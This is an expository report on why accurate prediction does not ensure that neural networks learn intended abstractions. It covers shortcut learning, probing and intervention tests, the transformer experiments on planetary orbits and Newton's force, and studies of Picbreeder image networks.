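# Design criteria beyond predictive accuracy for getting neural networks to learn intended abstractions

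## Why good predictions do not settle what a network has learned

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It processes an input, such as the pixels of a picture, through a series of layers. Each layer uses its weights to combine the numbers it receives and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. The last layer produces a prediction, such as a label for the picture or the next word of a text. Training usually starts from random weights. A program compares the network's predictions with the right answers, computes an error, called the loss, and adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. It repeats this until the loss stops falling. Because the loss is computed only from the predictions and the right answers, this procedure does not specify how the network should get from input to prediction.

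Designers often want a network to use a particular concept, which this report calls the intended abstraction. They may want a network that labels animals to respond to the animal, or a network that forecasts orbits to use the concept of force. A representation is the pattern of activations by which a network encodes information about its input. A design criterion is any requirement on training, architecture or internal variables beyond accurate prediction. One common form is an auxiliary loss, a term added to the prediction error that training also minimises. Such criteria can be useful because a network can predict accurately without learning the intended abstraction. For instance, it can forecast planetary positions well without encoding Newton's force.

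### What it means to hold an abstraction

People who argue about whether a network "understands" something often mean different things by the word. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes a definition of a world model that experimenters can check. The network's internal state is its activations at some chosen layer. The network contains a world model if a simple function, typically linear, maps that internal state to a simplified version of the process that produced the data. In symbols, if *w* is the state of the world, α the process of observing it, *f*₁ the part of the network up to that layer and φ the simplification, there must be a simple function *g* such that *g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*), at least approximately.

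Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a living room, the input is a camera picture, and the simplified image is the robot's position on a floor plan. If a linear function of the controller's activations gives that position, the controller contains a world model. The function must be simple because a complicated enough one could work out the position from the camera picture by itself, and its success would reveal little about the network.

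Three further conditions exclude trivial cases. A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function of the raw input gives the same result. It is *emergent* if no equally simple function of the output gives the same result, so that the task did not require the network to learn it. It is *causal* if it affects the network's output. None of these conditions concerns predictive accuracy. Li and colleagues point out that a lookup table could predict every board position in tic-tac-toe from the sequence of moves, but few people would say that the table has a model of the game.

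Researchers use the term "world model" in different ways. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) distinguishes world models meant for understanding the present situation from those meant for simulating what comes next. Li and colleagues require a network only to represent the current state, not to simulate future ones.

### Three arguments that prediction is not enough

Two solutions may give the same answers on the training data but different answers everywhere else. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes the standard example, in which networks failed to recognise a cow on a beach because detecting grass had been a successful way to detect cows. In a set of 10,000 pictures of cows and camels, the cows might nearly always stand on grass and the camels on sand. One rule labels a picture "cow" when it contains a cow, and the other when it contains grass. If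 100 pictures break the pattern, the grass rule scores 99% and the cow rule 100%, so training can favour the cow rule. If no pictures break it, both rules score 100%.

Ten million more pictures from the same pastures and deserts would not help separate the intended feature from the misleading cue. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves that the intended feature can be unidentifiable even with unlimited data if the misleading cue behaves the same way in every environment that supplies the data. The diversity of the environments matters more than their number.

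When two solutions fit the data equally well, the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some solutions over others, decides which one it learns. That bias can also outweigh a few exceptions. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) cites cases in which networks relied on the less predictive of two features, and attributes such preferences partly to how easily a network can extract each one. A rough calculation shows how strong the bias must be to outweigh the hundred exceptions. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) cites a result that Bayesian learning favors the solution with the lowest total of about *n* times its average loss plus λ log *n*, where *n* is the number of examples and λ measures the solution's complexity. A grass rule that gives its answers with 99% confidence has an average loss of about 0.056, or 560 over the 10,000 examples,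 while log 10,000 is about 9.2. The grass rule therefore still wins if its λ is lower than the cow rule's by more than about 61. This figure is only illustrative, because gradient training resembles Bayesian learning but is not the same.

Correct predictions on any amount of data, however varied, cannot settle how a network computes its answers, because two solutions can agree on every possible input and still work differently. For example, a program that tracks the tic-tac-toe board and a complete lookup table can give identical answers. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows this mathematically for about the simplest network with a hidden layer, which computes *W*₂*W*₁*x* from an input *x* and has hidden activations *W*₁*x*. Replacing *W*₁ with *QW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹, for any invertible matrix *Q*, leaves the output the same for every *x* but changes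 the hidden activations to *QW*₁*x*. Input directions that are irrelevant to the task add more freedom in choosing the weights. This leaves enough freedom that Braun and colleagues could choose weights that solved a classification task perfectly and arranged the hidden activations of its items in the shape of an elephant.

Nonlinear networks can also compute the same function with different internal representations. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) constructed networks that give exactly the same outputs for all inputs, yet the similarities between inputs in one network's internal representations are nearly uncorrelated with those in another's. Networks that produce the same image, pixel for pixel, can also differ internally in this way.

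This freedom is limited, at least in the last layer. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) considers a family of models that includes standard classifiers and language models. If two of these models give exactly equal probabilities for every input, and their outputs are varied enough, their last-layer representations are the same up to an invertible linear map. Whether this holds for earlier layers is an open question. Nearly equal probabilities do not guarantee similar representations. Nielsen and colleagues built pairs of models whose predictions differed by only 0.0001 in Kullback–Leibler divergence but whose representations had a mean correlation of about 0.001. The mismatch was milder under ordinary training, where two image classifiers with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 had representations that correlated at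 0.55.

Finally, the unintended solution may predict better than the intended concept, in which case reducing training error favours the wrong one. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) showed this with handwritten digits in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. They trained a network to tell low digits from high ones, but flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that no rule based on shape could exceed 75% accuracy. They also coloured the digits so that colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in the other. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training data, but only 17.1% on a test set where the relation between colour and label was reversed.

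Language models provided an early example of this. *TruthfulQA* (2021) collected questions that people often answer falsely, and GPT-3 tended to repeat the falsehoods because they were likely continuations of human text. When asked for the closest supermarket, GPT-3 named the corner of Main Street and Elm Street. *Truthful AI* (2021) attributes such errors to the model being good at its training objective. If truth is the intended abstraction, a model can still predict text better by learning what people would write than by learning what is true.

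*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a closely related case, in which a spurious feature carries information about the answer that the intended feature lacks, but only in training. Colour carries such extra information in training, but it does not fit the definition because it still carries information about the label in the test set, where the relation is reversed. Grass, in the cow example, does not fit either, because the animal already determines the label and grass adds no information.

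The remedy depends on how the intended and unintended solutions compare. If they predict equally well on the training pictures but differ on others, more varied pictures can separate them. If they agree on every input, only a requirement on the network's interior can separate them. If the unintended solution predicts better, a criterion that favors the intended one has to give up some training accuracy. The method of Arjovsky and colleagues, which looks for a representation on which the same final classifier is optimal in every training set, lowered training accuracy to 70.8% and raised test accuracy to 66.9%.

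### What prediction does deliver

None of this makes prediction a poor teacher. The best case for it comes from two theorems.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to reach a sufficiently wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. They estimate the probability of each transition from the agent's choices between pairs of goals, and the estimate improves as the agent handles longer goals or fails less. For an agent that handles goals of up to 101 steps and succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent, their bound limits the error to at most about 0.075 for a transition with probability 0.5. The choices of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes do not constrain these probabilities at all. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and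 Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random.

However, the theorem concerns what an agent's behaviour implies and holds for any architecture, even a gigantic lookup table with the same behaviour. It therefore does not establish that the agent has a world model in the sense of Li and colleagues, which requires a simple map from the agent's internal state.

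Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, come closer to that sense. They treat text as the product of hidden discrete concepts, and prove that a model trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) learns a last-layer representation that is approximately a linear function of the log-probabilities of those concepts. The proof assumes that the outputs are varied enough, that the text nearly reveals the concepts behind it, and that the predictions match the true distribution. The last assumption is delicate, given what Nielsen and colleagues found about nearly equal predictions. The concepts that generate the text also need not be the ones a designer wants, since a writer's false beliefs shape a sentence as much as true ones do.

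Empirical results agree with the theorems. Nielsen and colleagues trained networks with layers 16 to 256 units wide on a toy task, and the wider ones had more similar representations, in line with a broader tendency for representations to converge with scale. Varied data can easily break many ties between cues that predict equally well. Adding a few hundred photographs of cows on beaches, for example, makes grass a less accurate cue than the cow itself. But someone must first suspect that the network relies on grass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* also reports cues that people can hardly see, and nobody would think to collect counterexamples to those.

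### Testing for the intended abstraction

Researchers mostly use three kinds of test to find out whether a network holds a concept.

A linear probe is a linear model trained to predict some quantity, such as the robot's position, from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the quantity can be decoded from the activations, but the network may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the information may be left over from earlier processing, and that later layers may never access it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses another difficulty, which is that the probe may have learned something that merely correlates with the quantity. This is the same problem as in the cow-and-grass example. A linear probe can also fail when the information is present. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered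 grammatical structure more accurately than comparable linear ones. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses.

In an intervention, experimenters change an internal activation and observe how the output changes. Li and colleagues cite a network from 2017 that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews and had a single neuron that tracked the reviewer's mood. When the experimenters fixed that neuron at one value, the network wrote positive text, and when they fixed it at another, it wrote negative text. This is much better evidence that a network uses the information than any probe gives, and the two tests can disagree. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two models that handle both images and text, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL. Probes for spatial information were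 at least 99.9% accurate in every layer of both. In Chameleon, intervening along a single direction had the expected effect. In the part of BAGEL that interprets input, neither a single direction nor a 16-dimensional subspace gave a selective effect. The paper's interpretation is that the information is entangled with the model's general capacity, so a null result does not prove that a concept is absent. A positive result is also limited to the inputs and changes that the experimenters tried.

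A transfer test applies the network to a new task, or to new conditions, where the intended abstraction would help and the likely substitutes would not. Such tests, including the cow on the beach, can expose a network that relies on grass or colour, and they measure what users care about. But they reveal little about the network's internal representations. Braun and colleagues proved that their two-layer networks can reach the lowest possible error on a second dataset with almost arbitrary hidden activations. Requiring robustness to random noise in the weights did tie the representation to the task, which suggests that a requirement on the weights can constrain representations in a way that another dataset cannot.

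A quantity used as a training loss needs a separate test, because training may lower it without the network learning the intended concept. Arjovsky and colleagues found this problem in their first penalty, the squared distance between a fixed final classifier and the best classifier for each training set. In their toy problem, a coefficient *c* sets how strongly the representation depends on a misleading variable. The penalty is zero at the correct value, *c* = 0. With a noise variance of 10, however, it is about 83 at *c* = 0.1 and only 1.7 at *c* = 1, so a training run that follows the slope moves towards the misleading variable. In a second version, shrinking the representation while enlarging the classifier by the same factor drives the penalty to zero without changing any prediction. They fixed both defects, but a low penalty alone would not have revealed either. Probe accuracy similarly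 loses its value as evidence once it becomes part of the loss, because training can then make a quantity readable without causing later layers to use it.

### Formal and informal criteria

Design criteria can be formal or informal. A formal criterion comes with a theorem that, under stated assumptions, any network that meets the criterion has the intended abstraction. These theorems usually establish identifiability, meaning that the data and the assumptions determine the hidden variables up to harmless changes such as relabelling. An informal criterion is a description in words or a proxy measure, and only experience supports the claim that a network that meets it has the intended abstraction.

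Invariant risk minimization has a theoretical guarantee in some settings and only experimental support in others. For linear representations, Arjovsky and colleagues proved that invariance across the training environments extends to all environments, provided that the training environments are diverse enough and that their number grows with the size of the representation. They tried to state a matching condition for nonlinear networks but could not. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) later described a simple setting in which minimising their objective selects an invariant predictor that generalises worse. The coloured-digit network is nonlinear and had two training environments, so its 66.9% accuracy on the test set is an experimental result without a theoretical guarantee.

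## Planetary orbits: three design changes that produce Newton's force

Early in the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His rule predicts where a planet will be but does not explain the shape of its orbit. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from an attractive force between the sun and each planet, *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The same law applies to tides and falling stones, which Kepler's ellipses do not cover. A network could predict orbits accurately by using this force or by fitting ellipses, so orbits are a convenient test case in which force is the intended abstraction and ellipse-fitting is its rival.

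### Accurate orbits without a law of force

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, with 109 million weights on simulated solar systems. Each of the 10 million training sequences listed the positions of a star and up to ten planets at regular intervals of either a week or six months, totaling 20 billion tokens. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins covering −50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the earth to the sun). The network had to predict the bins of the next position.

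The model's predictions on new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, meaning they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation. A hundred steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousand times smaller than that of a baseline that repeats the last known position.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network by briefly training it further to predict force. In one experiment, they supplied the true force, both its direction and strength, at 1% of the positions in our solar system, and the network predicted the force at the other positions poorly. In a larger experiment with 10,000 simulated systems, the network predicted only the force's strength. They took five random samples of 1,000 predictions and searched each for a short formula that fit the numbers, using a computer method called symbolic regression.

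The search returned a different formula each time. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and another was *F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁). Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance *r*.

The search can find Newton's law when the predictions follow it. Vafa and colleagues gave a simple nearest-neighbour method the true masses, relative positions and velocities, and the search recovered the correct law from its predictions on all five samples. They also trained a second transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, to test whether the sun's dominance had caused the failure. The search then gave another incorrect law, *F* ∝ *m*₁/*e*ʳ.

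The five formulas do not show that the network contains five separate laws. Vafa and colleagues call the samples galaxies, but all five came from one fine-tuned network and one pool of test systems, and a single network computes a single function. More likely, no short formula fits the network's predictions well, so the search returned a different poor fit for each sample. The network still failed to generalise as Newton's law would.

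In a small additional test, Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the coordinates of five simulated planets. They also supplied the strength of the force at 10 of 450 time steps, without telling the models that these numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the remaining steps were poor.

### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one of many quantities that depend on the state of a solar system. To test for the state in general, Vafa and colleagues devised the inductive bias probe. It assumes that a learner's inductive bias shows in how it generalises from a few examples.

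An experimenter first postulates a world model, here a rule φ that assigns each input *x* to a state φ(*x*). The experimenter then gives every state a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tunes a copy of the network on 100 inputs labelled this way, and records its predictions for other inputs. Vafa and colleagues did this with 100 random labellings, starting each time from the same pre-trained network. No single prediction is right or wrong, because 100 examples may not reveal the label of every state, so the experimenter looks at which inputs repeatedly receive the same prediction as each other.

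Two measures summarise it. The inductive bias towards respecting state (R-IB) is the probability that two inputs in the same state receive the same prediction. The inductive bias towards distinguishing state (D-IB) is the probability that two inputs in different states receive different predictions. Neither measure means much alone, because a network that always answers 0 respects states perfectly but does not distinguish them at all. Even a perfect learner would give two different states the same label half the time by chance, so Vafa and colleagues rescaled both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

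The state of a solar system is a list of continuous numbers, so the test for orbits used linear functions of the state instead of random labels. It compared the transformer with a learner that had direct access to the state. The transformer made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in very similar states.

Vafa and colleagues also tried two worlds with a finite number of states. One is a lattice, a row of positions along which something moves. MIT's news article *Can large language models figure out the real world?* illustrates it with a frog that jumps between lily pads and calls out "right", "left" or "stay". The calls are the tokens and the current pad is the state. The other world is the board game Othello, where the tokens are moves and the state is the arrangement of tiles on an 8×8 board. They trained five kinds of network to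 predict the next token. Every network's top prediction was always legal on a lattice with five pads, and legal at least 99% of the time in Othello.

Vafa and colleagues got much worse probe scores. In the table, RNN and LSTM are older designs that process a sequence one step at a time. Mamba and Mamba-2 are newer designs that also carry a state forward from step to step.

| Network | Lattice, respecting | Lattice, distinguishing | Othello, respecting | Othello, distinguishing |
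|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer without prediction training | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

On the lattice, the networks scored well with two pads but worse as the number rose to five, and the transformer scored lowest throughout. In Othello, training on 20 million games did not improve the transformer's scores. A transformer trained on the same small tasks from random weights scored about the same on respecting boards and higher on distinguishing them.

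The networks seem to group boards by their legal next moves. Two different Othello boards can allow the same moves, and a network that has to name a legal next move gains nothing at that step from telling them apart. On the lattice, the three middle pads allow the same calls. Vafa and colleagues therefore calculated the distinguishing score separately for pairs with different legal moves and pairs with the same legal moves. On Othello boards, the transformer scored 0.63 for the first kind and only 0.46 for the second. All five networks scored higher on pairs with different legal moves, in both worlds. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned Mamba networks to reconstruct the whole board. The reconstructions often had wrong tiles but the right set of legal moves. The networks had learned a coarser concept than the board, which is enough for the task they trained on.

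A network with a low score can still have learned something useful about the board from prediction. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to report which colour had more tiles, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a transformer that learned the task from random weights. They report correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 between the probe scores and performance on tasks of this kind. However, the RNN distinguished Othello boards best of the five trained networks but had the lowest accuracy on the tile-counting task, at 79.2%.

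### Smoothness in space

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn et al., 2026) investigates the cause of the failure on orbits and proposes three design changes.

Their first change concerns the bins. A transformer represents each token by a vector of numbers, called an embedding, which starts out random. In the network of Vafa and colleagues, neighbouring bins lay only about 0.014 astronomical units apart, but their initial embeddings were as unrelated as those of bins at opposite ends of the axis. The network had to learn from data which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the trained network's embeddings, and it recovered the coordinates with an R² of 0.86. When they mapped a circular orbit through these embeddings, it broke up into four blurred clouds, one for each quarter of the circle. They argue that a network without accurate positions cannot compute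 distances, and therefore forces.

To find out what a good map of space requires, they trained small transformers on an easier problem, a point that moves back and forth along a line as a sine wave. They varied the number of training tokens *D* and the number of bins *V* (the vocabulary), and measured how well a linear probe could recover each bin's coordinate. The results fitted the formula

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 *D*^(−1.15) *V*^(1.33).

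More data improves the map, but more bins make it worse because each bin then appears less often in the data. Doubling the number of bins multiplies the error by 2^1.33, or about 2.5. To cancel this, the data must grow by a factor of 2^(1.33/1.15), or about 2.2. By the same formula, 7,000 bins need roughly 100 times as much data as 128 bins for an equally good map.

Larger embeddings did not solve the problem. The map improved until the embeddings had about eight numbers each and then levelled off. With 7,000 bins, embeddings of 768 numbers were at best slightly better than embeddings of 32, and possibly worse.

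The formula does not hold at the scale of the original experiment. For 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens, it gives 1 − R² of about one ten-millionth, while the measured value was 0.14. Liu and colleagues had fitted it to runs with at most 1,024 bins and about 100,000 tokens of a simpler kind of data. When they trained on up to 100 million tokens with 7,000 bins, the map improved much more slowly than in those runs. Improving the map through data alone therefore seems to require a great deal of it. Using fewer bins requires less data, but bins that are too wide make the predictions coarse. The simplest solution is to drop the bins and supply the coordinates as continuous numbers, so that nearby points are already nearby as inputs.

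### Stability, and a context of two positions

With continuous coordinates, small errors accumulate over a long forecast of an orbit, because the program feeds each prediction back into the network as input. Bins limit this error by restricting every prediction to a fixed set of positions. Without bins, the forecasts of Liu and colleagues often had the planet falling into the sun or flying off to infinity. Vafa and colleagues had also tried continuous coordinates and found that bins worked better.

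The second change, which Liu and colleagues took from work on image generation, is to add random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the correct answer exact. If **r**ᵢ is the position at step *i*, *f* the network, ε random noise and σ its size, training minimises the sum over all steps of

‖**r**ᵢ₊₁ − *f*(**r**ᵢ + σεᵢ, …, **r**₀ + σε₀)‖².

The network thus learns to predict well from slightly wrong inputs, like those it receives when it runs on its own output. A noise level of 0.1 worked best in their illustration, where the orbits had semi-major axes between 0.5 and 2 units. With the best noise level, continuous coordinates gave more accurate forecasts than the best choice of bins at every amount of data tested. Without noise, continuous coordinates could do worse than bins when data were plentiful, which may explain what Vafa and colleagues had found.

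Smooth and stable inputs still did not give a precise representation of force. For that, Liu and colleagues made a third change and reduced the context, the number of past positions available to the network, from 100 to 2. The reason lies in the form of Newton's law, which determines a planet's acceleration. For a short time step Δ*t* and a star of mass *M*, the law implies approximately

**r**ᵢ₊₁ ≈ 2**r**ᵢ − **r**ᵢ₋₁ − Δ*t*² *GM* **r**ᵢ/‖**r**ᵢ‖³.

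The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last term bends the path towards the star. If the last two positions are exact, earlier positions add no information.

Liu and colleagues then fitted linear probes at many places inside the networks and reported the best result for each quantity. The probes recovered the strength of the force and its horizontal and vertical components with an R² of about 0.999 at a context of 2, but only about 0.9 at a context of 100. The pattern was reversed for the lengths of the ellipse's two half-axes and a vector that gives its direction and elongation. For these, R² was about 0.998 at a context of 100 and about 0.9 at a context of 2. Between these extremes, as the context grew, the probes recovered the ellipse steadily better and the force steadily worse.

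An R² of 0.9 leaves a hundred times as much variation unexplained as 0.999, but the information can still be present. Two nearby positions give a planet's velocity, and in these simulations position and velocity determine the whole ellipse. Both networks therefore receive enough information for either description, but they differ in which one they encode precisely.

### The better predictor was Keplerian

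The network with the longer context forecast orbits more accurately, but it did so by fitting ellipses. Anyone choosing between the two by prediction error would have discarded the network that encodes force. The coloured-digit experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues involved the same trade-off.

Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to noise, and a rough calculation shows how large its effect can be. In their units, a planet on a circular orbit at distance 1 moves at speed 1, and the observations are 0.2 time units apart. If each position has a random error of 0.1 in each direction, a velocity calculated from two positions is off by about 0.1 × √2/0.2, or 0.7, in each direction. These errors largely average out over a hundred positions.

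Liu and colleagues write in the abstract of *From Kepler to Newton* that the biases "do not need to know that much about the underlying law". This is fair for continuous coordinates and for noise, which would suit many physical processes. But they chose a context of two because Newton's law is a second-order equation, one that determines an acceleration. A scientist studying an unknown process would not have that information, and a search for the context with the lowest error would have led away from two.

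A context of two entries also relies on simplified data and would not work on the original data from Vafa and colleagues. Liu and colleagues fixed the product *GM* at 1 in every simulation, so a planet's position determines its acceleration. Vafa and colleagues varied the star's mass between 0.5 and 5 times that of the sun, and their network had to infer it from the motion. This requires at least three positions, because the same two positions are compatible with a strong pull or a weak one. The original sequences also list several planets in turn, so the last two entries often belong to different planets.

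Using a short context is an informal criterion, because no theorem links it to a representation of force. The evidence for it comes from the probes, which a network can pass somewhat more easily than it seems. Rearranging the approximate equation gives the force as a linear combination of three positions, two of which are the network's inputs and the third its output. A network that predicted well by some other method would therefore already have most of what a linear probe needs. This cannot fully explain the probe results, however, because the approximation is poor close to the star, where a planet moves far in one time step, and the probes also recovered the strength of the force, which is not a linear function of positions.

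Liu and colleagues report no interventions to check whether the network uses the force in its predictions. Vafa and colleagues had tested the original network by fine-tuning it to predict force, and it failed. Liu and colleagues did not repeat this test, so their result does not show that the network with a context of two would pass it.

### A dispute about the test

The two studies might disagree partly because fine-tuning is a bad way to find out what a network has learned. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size. They kept its weights frozen and fitted a linear probe for force to the activations of a late layer. Across 50 sets of test systems unlike those in training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on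 the raw coordinates. When they fine-tuned the whole network instead, as the original study did, its force predictions had a correlation of 0.05.

Internò and colleagues attribute this to fine-tuning damaging the representation. In the later layers, activations after fine-tuning bore little resemblance to those before it. The planet's speed and its distance from the star became harder to read from single neurons, with correlations about 0.15 lower, while the masses stayed as readable as before. They think the damage occurred because the fine-tuning data was narrow. The star's mass was always 1, so the network could lower its error without a general law.

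Fine-tuning can also overstate what a network had already learned. In simulations of supernovae, which none of the tested networks predicted well, a linear probe for energy on the frozen network reached a correlation of only about 0.2. Full fine-tuning reached 0.71, presumably because the network learned energy from the new labels.

These results suggest that the original network did contain something like force. They also weaken Liu and colleagues' argument that a poor map in the embeddings rules force out, since later layers can apparently make up for much of it. But the recovered law is only partial. When Internò and colleagues ran a symbolic regression on the probe's output, the best formula was 0.1/*r*² plus a sine term that they treat as noise. In a simpler candidate, 1/(1/*r* + 1.16), force grows with distance. They also chose the layer by its performance on the same test systems,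 which probably inflates the 0.91 figure slightly.

Narrow data does not fully explain the failure either. That explanation fits the experiment on our own solar system, which has only one star. But in their larger experiment, Vafa and colleagues describe drawing the fine-tuning systems from a wide range of star masses, and the force law still did not appear. Their conclusion was also about how the network generalises when it learns a new task. A network can encode force approximately and still fail to use it during fine-tuning, so the probe's success would not help someone who needs force predictions from a fine-tuned network.

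### Other designs for the same problem

*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs by fine-tuning models on force. Its transformers were about as large as the original and kept both the bins and the long context, but trained on only 100,000 orbits.

One design added an auxiliary loss that trained the network to also predict the planet's angular momentum, which depends on mass, distance and sideways speed and stays constant along an orbit. Averaged over five training runs, the mean squared error of the network's forecasts fell from 0.86 to 0.14 square astronomical units, and every run improved. However, the auxiliary loss gave mixed results when Christou and colleagues fine-tuned the networks to predict force. A criterion drawn from physics can therefore improve forecasts without reliably bringing the network closer to the intended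 concept. Conservation also may not be why the forecasts improved. In a control, the network was trained to predict a quantity that is not conserved, and the angular-momentum version beat it in only three of five runs.

Another design improved force predictions. It described each planet's movement relative to its star, and its auxiliary loss trained the network to predict how its own representation of a planet would change as the planet moved. Christou and colleagues then fine-tuned each network with 25 force labels per orbit and measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true force directions, which is 1 when the two agree. Over 16 combinations of planet and time interval, the average rose from 0.337 for the plain network to 0.544. These averages correspond to angles of about 70 and 57 degrees, so a typical prediction was still far off, and the comparison used only one trained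 network per design. Still, the result shows progress on a transfer test without limiting the context to two positions.

Structure does not always reduce accuracy. *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (Guo and Liu, 2026) applied similar ideas to grids of black and white cells. A fixed rule determines each cell's next colour from its present colour and the number of its black neighbours. The network receives eight successive grids and must predict the next eight, under a rule that was not used in training. An ordinary image-processing network predicted 96.3% of the cells correctly but only 18.9% of the sequences without an error. A small transformer predicted 25.8% of the sequences correctly in full. When Guo and Liu attached the colours of each cell's neighbourhood in the previous grid to that cell's token, the same transformer predicted 99.9% correctly in full.

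Making the networks larger did not make up for lacking this structure. Among four standard transformers, the best completed 85.6% of the sequences with about 0.9 million weights, while the largest completed 52.7% with 6.6 million. A specialised transformer completed all of them with 2,600 weights, because its design stored each observed situation together with what followed it. Here too, the designers knew which cells mattered. Unlike in the orbit experiments, however, the structure that matched the rule also gave the best predictions. One likely reason is that the automata offer no equally good substitute for the rule, as Kepler's ellipses were for Newton's force. The networks also had to handle more than 100,000 different rules, so memorising one pattern of behaviour would not have helped.

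In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu also proposes this kind of variety as one of the remedies for orbits. He thinks the Keplerian network does have a valid world model, and that training on planetary motion alone does not favor Newton's model over it. Newton's law also covers chaotic motion, such as that of three stars of similar mass, which ellipses cannot describe. Liu considers a hard limit on context undesirable because generating video, for example, requires consistency over long periods. He suggests restricting only some of a transformer's attention heads (the components that draw on earlier positions) to the recent past, so that the others can still use the whole sequence.

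## Image networks: rewarding regular internal patterns

In the orbit experiments, the force was already known, so the experimenters could design for it and probe for it. For most tasks, nobody knows in advance which internal quantities a network should have, so a useful design criterion would have to reward a property that good representations share. One candidate is regularity, which researchers have tested on small networks that draw pictures, where a person can look at every neuron's behaviour.

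### Networks whose neurons are visible

Picbreeder was a website where visitors bred pictures. It displayed 15 pictures at a time, the visitor chose one or more as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm made the next 15 by randomly altering and crossing them. Visitors could publish a picture for others to continue from. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) uses an archive of 9,758 pictures published between 2008 and about 2016. The ancestors of one car picture in the archive include a frog, an eye and a face, because visitors had no fixed goal and followed whatever looked interesting.

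Each picture is the output of a small neural network called a compositional pattern-producing network. The network takes a pixel's coordinates *x* and *y*, its distance from the centre and a constant, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every pixel draws the picture. Each hidden neuron also produces one number per pixel, so its activations form a picture that shows its output for every input.

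The neurons apply various functions, including sine waves and the bell-shaped Gaussian curve. A neuron that applies a Gaussian to *x* has the same output at *x* and −*x*, so anything the network computes from only that neuron and *y* is left-right symmetric. A single neuron near the input can therefore give both halves of a face the same features.

### The same skull with two different interiors

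In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent, the usual training procedure, to train networks to draw the same pictures as three evolved networks, which draw a skull, a butterfly and an apple. All three attempts to train on the skull network's original wiring, where connections skip irregularly from layer to layer, got stuck. They therefore converted each evolved network into ordinary layers that perform exactly the same computation, replaced its weights with random ones, and trained it for 100,000 steps on all 65,536 pixels. The resulting skull looks identical to the original.

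The hidden neurons look very different in the two networks. In the evolved skull network, symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, symmetry apparently does not appear until the output layer, and the 12 layers before it show irregular patterns.

Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of interior a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes the same thing separately in several places, such as once for each half of the skull. It is entangled because aspects of the picture that should be independent affect each other, as the stem and body do in the trained apple network. In a unified factored representation, the network computes each regularity once and reuses it, and different parts of the network control different aspects of the picture.

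The main evidence that the difference matters comes from weight sweeps, in which an experimenter varies one weight over a range and redraws the picture at each value. A sweep resembles an intervention, but it changes a weight instead of an activation. In the evolved skull network, sweeping one weight changes the height of the mouth, and sweeping another makes the skull wink. In the evolved apple network, sweeping a single weight swings the stem around the top of the apple. In the trained networks, sweeps mostly smear the picture and break its symmetry. Kumar and colleagues chose which sweeps to print, but they also published all the others.

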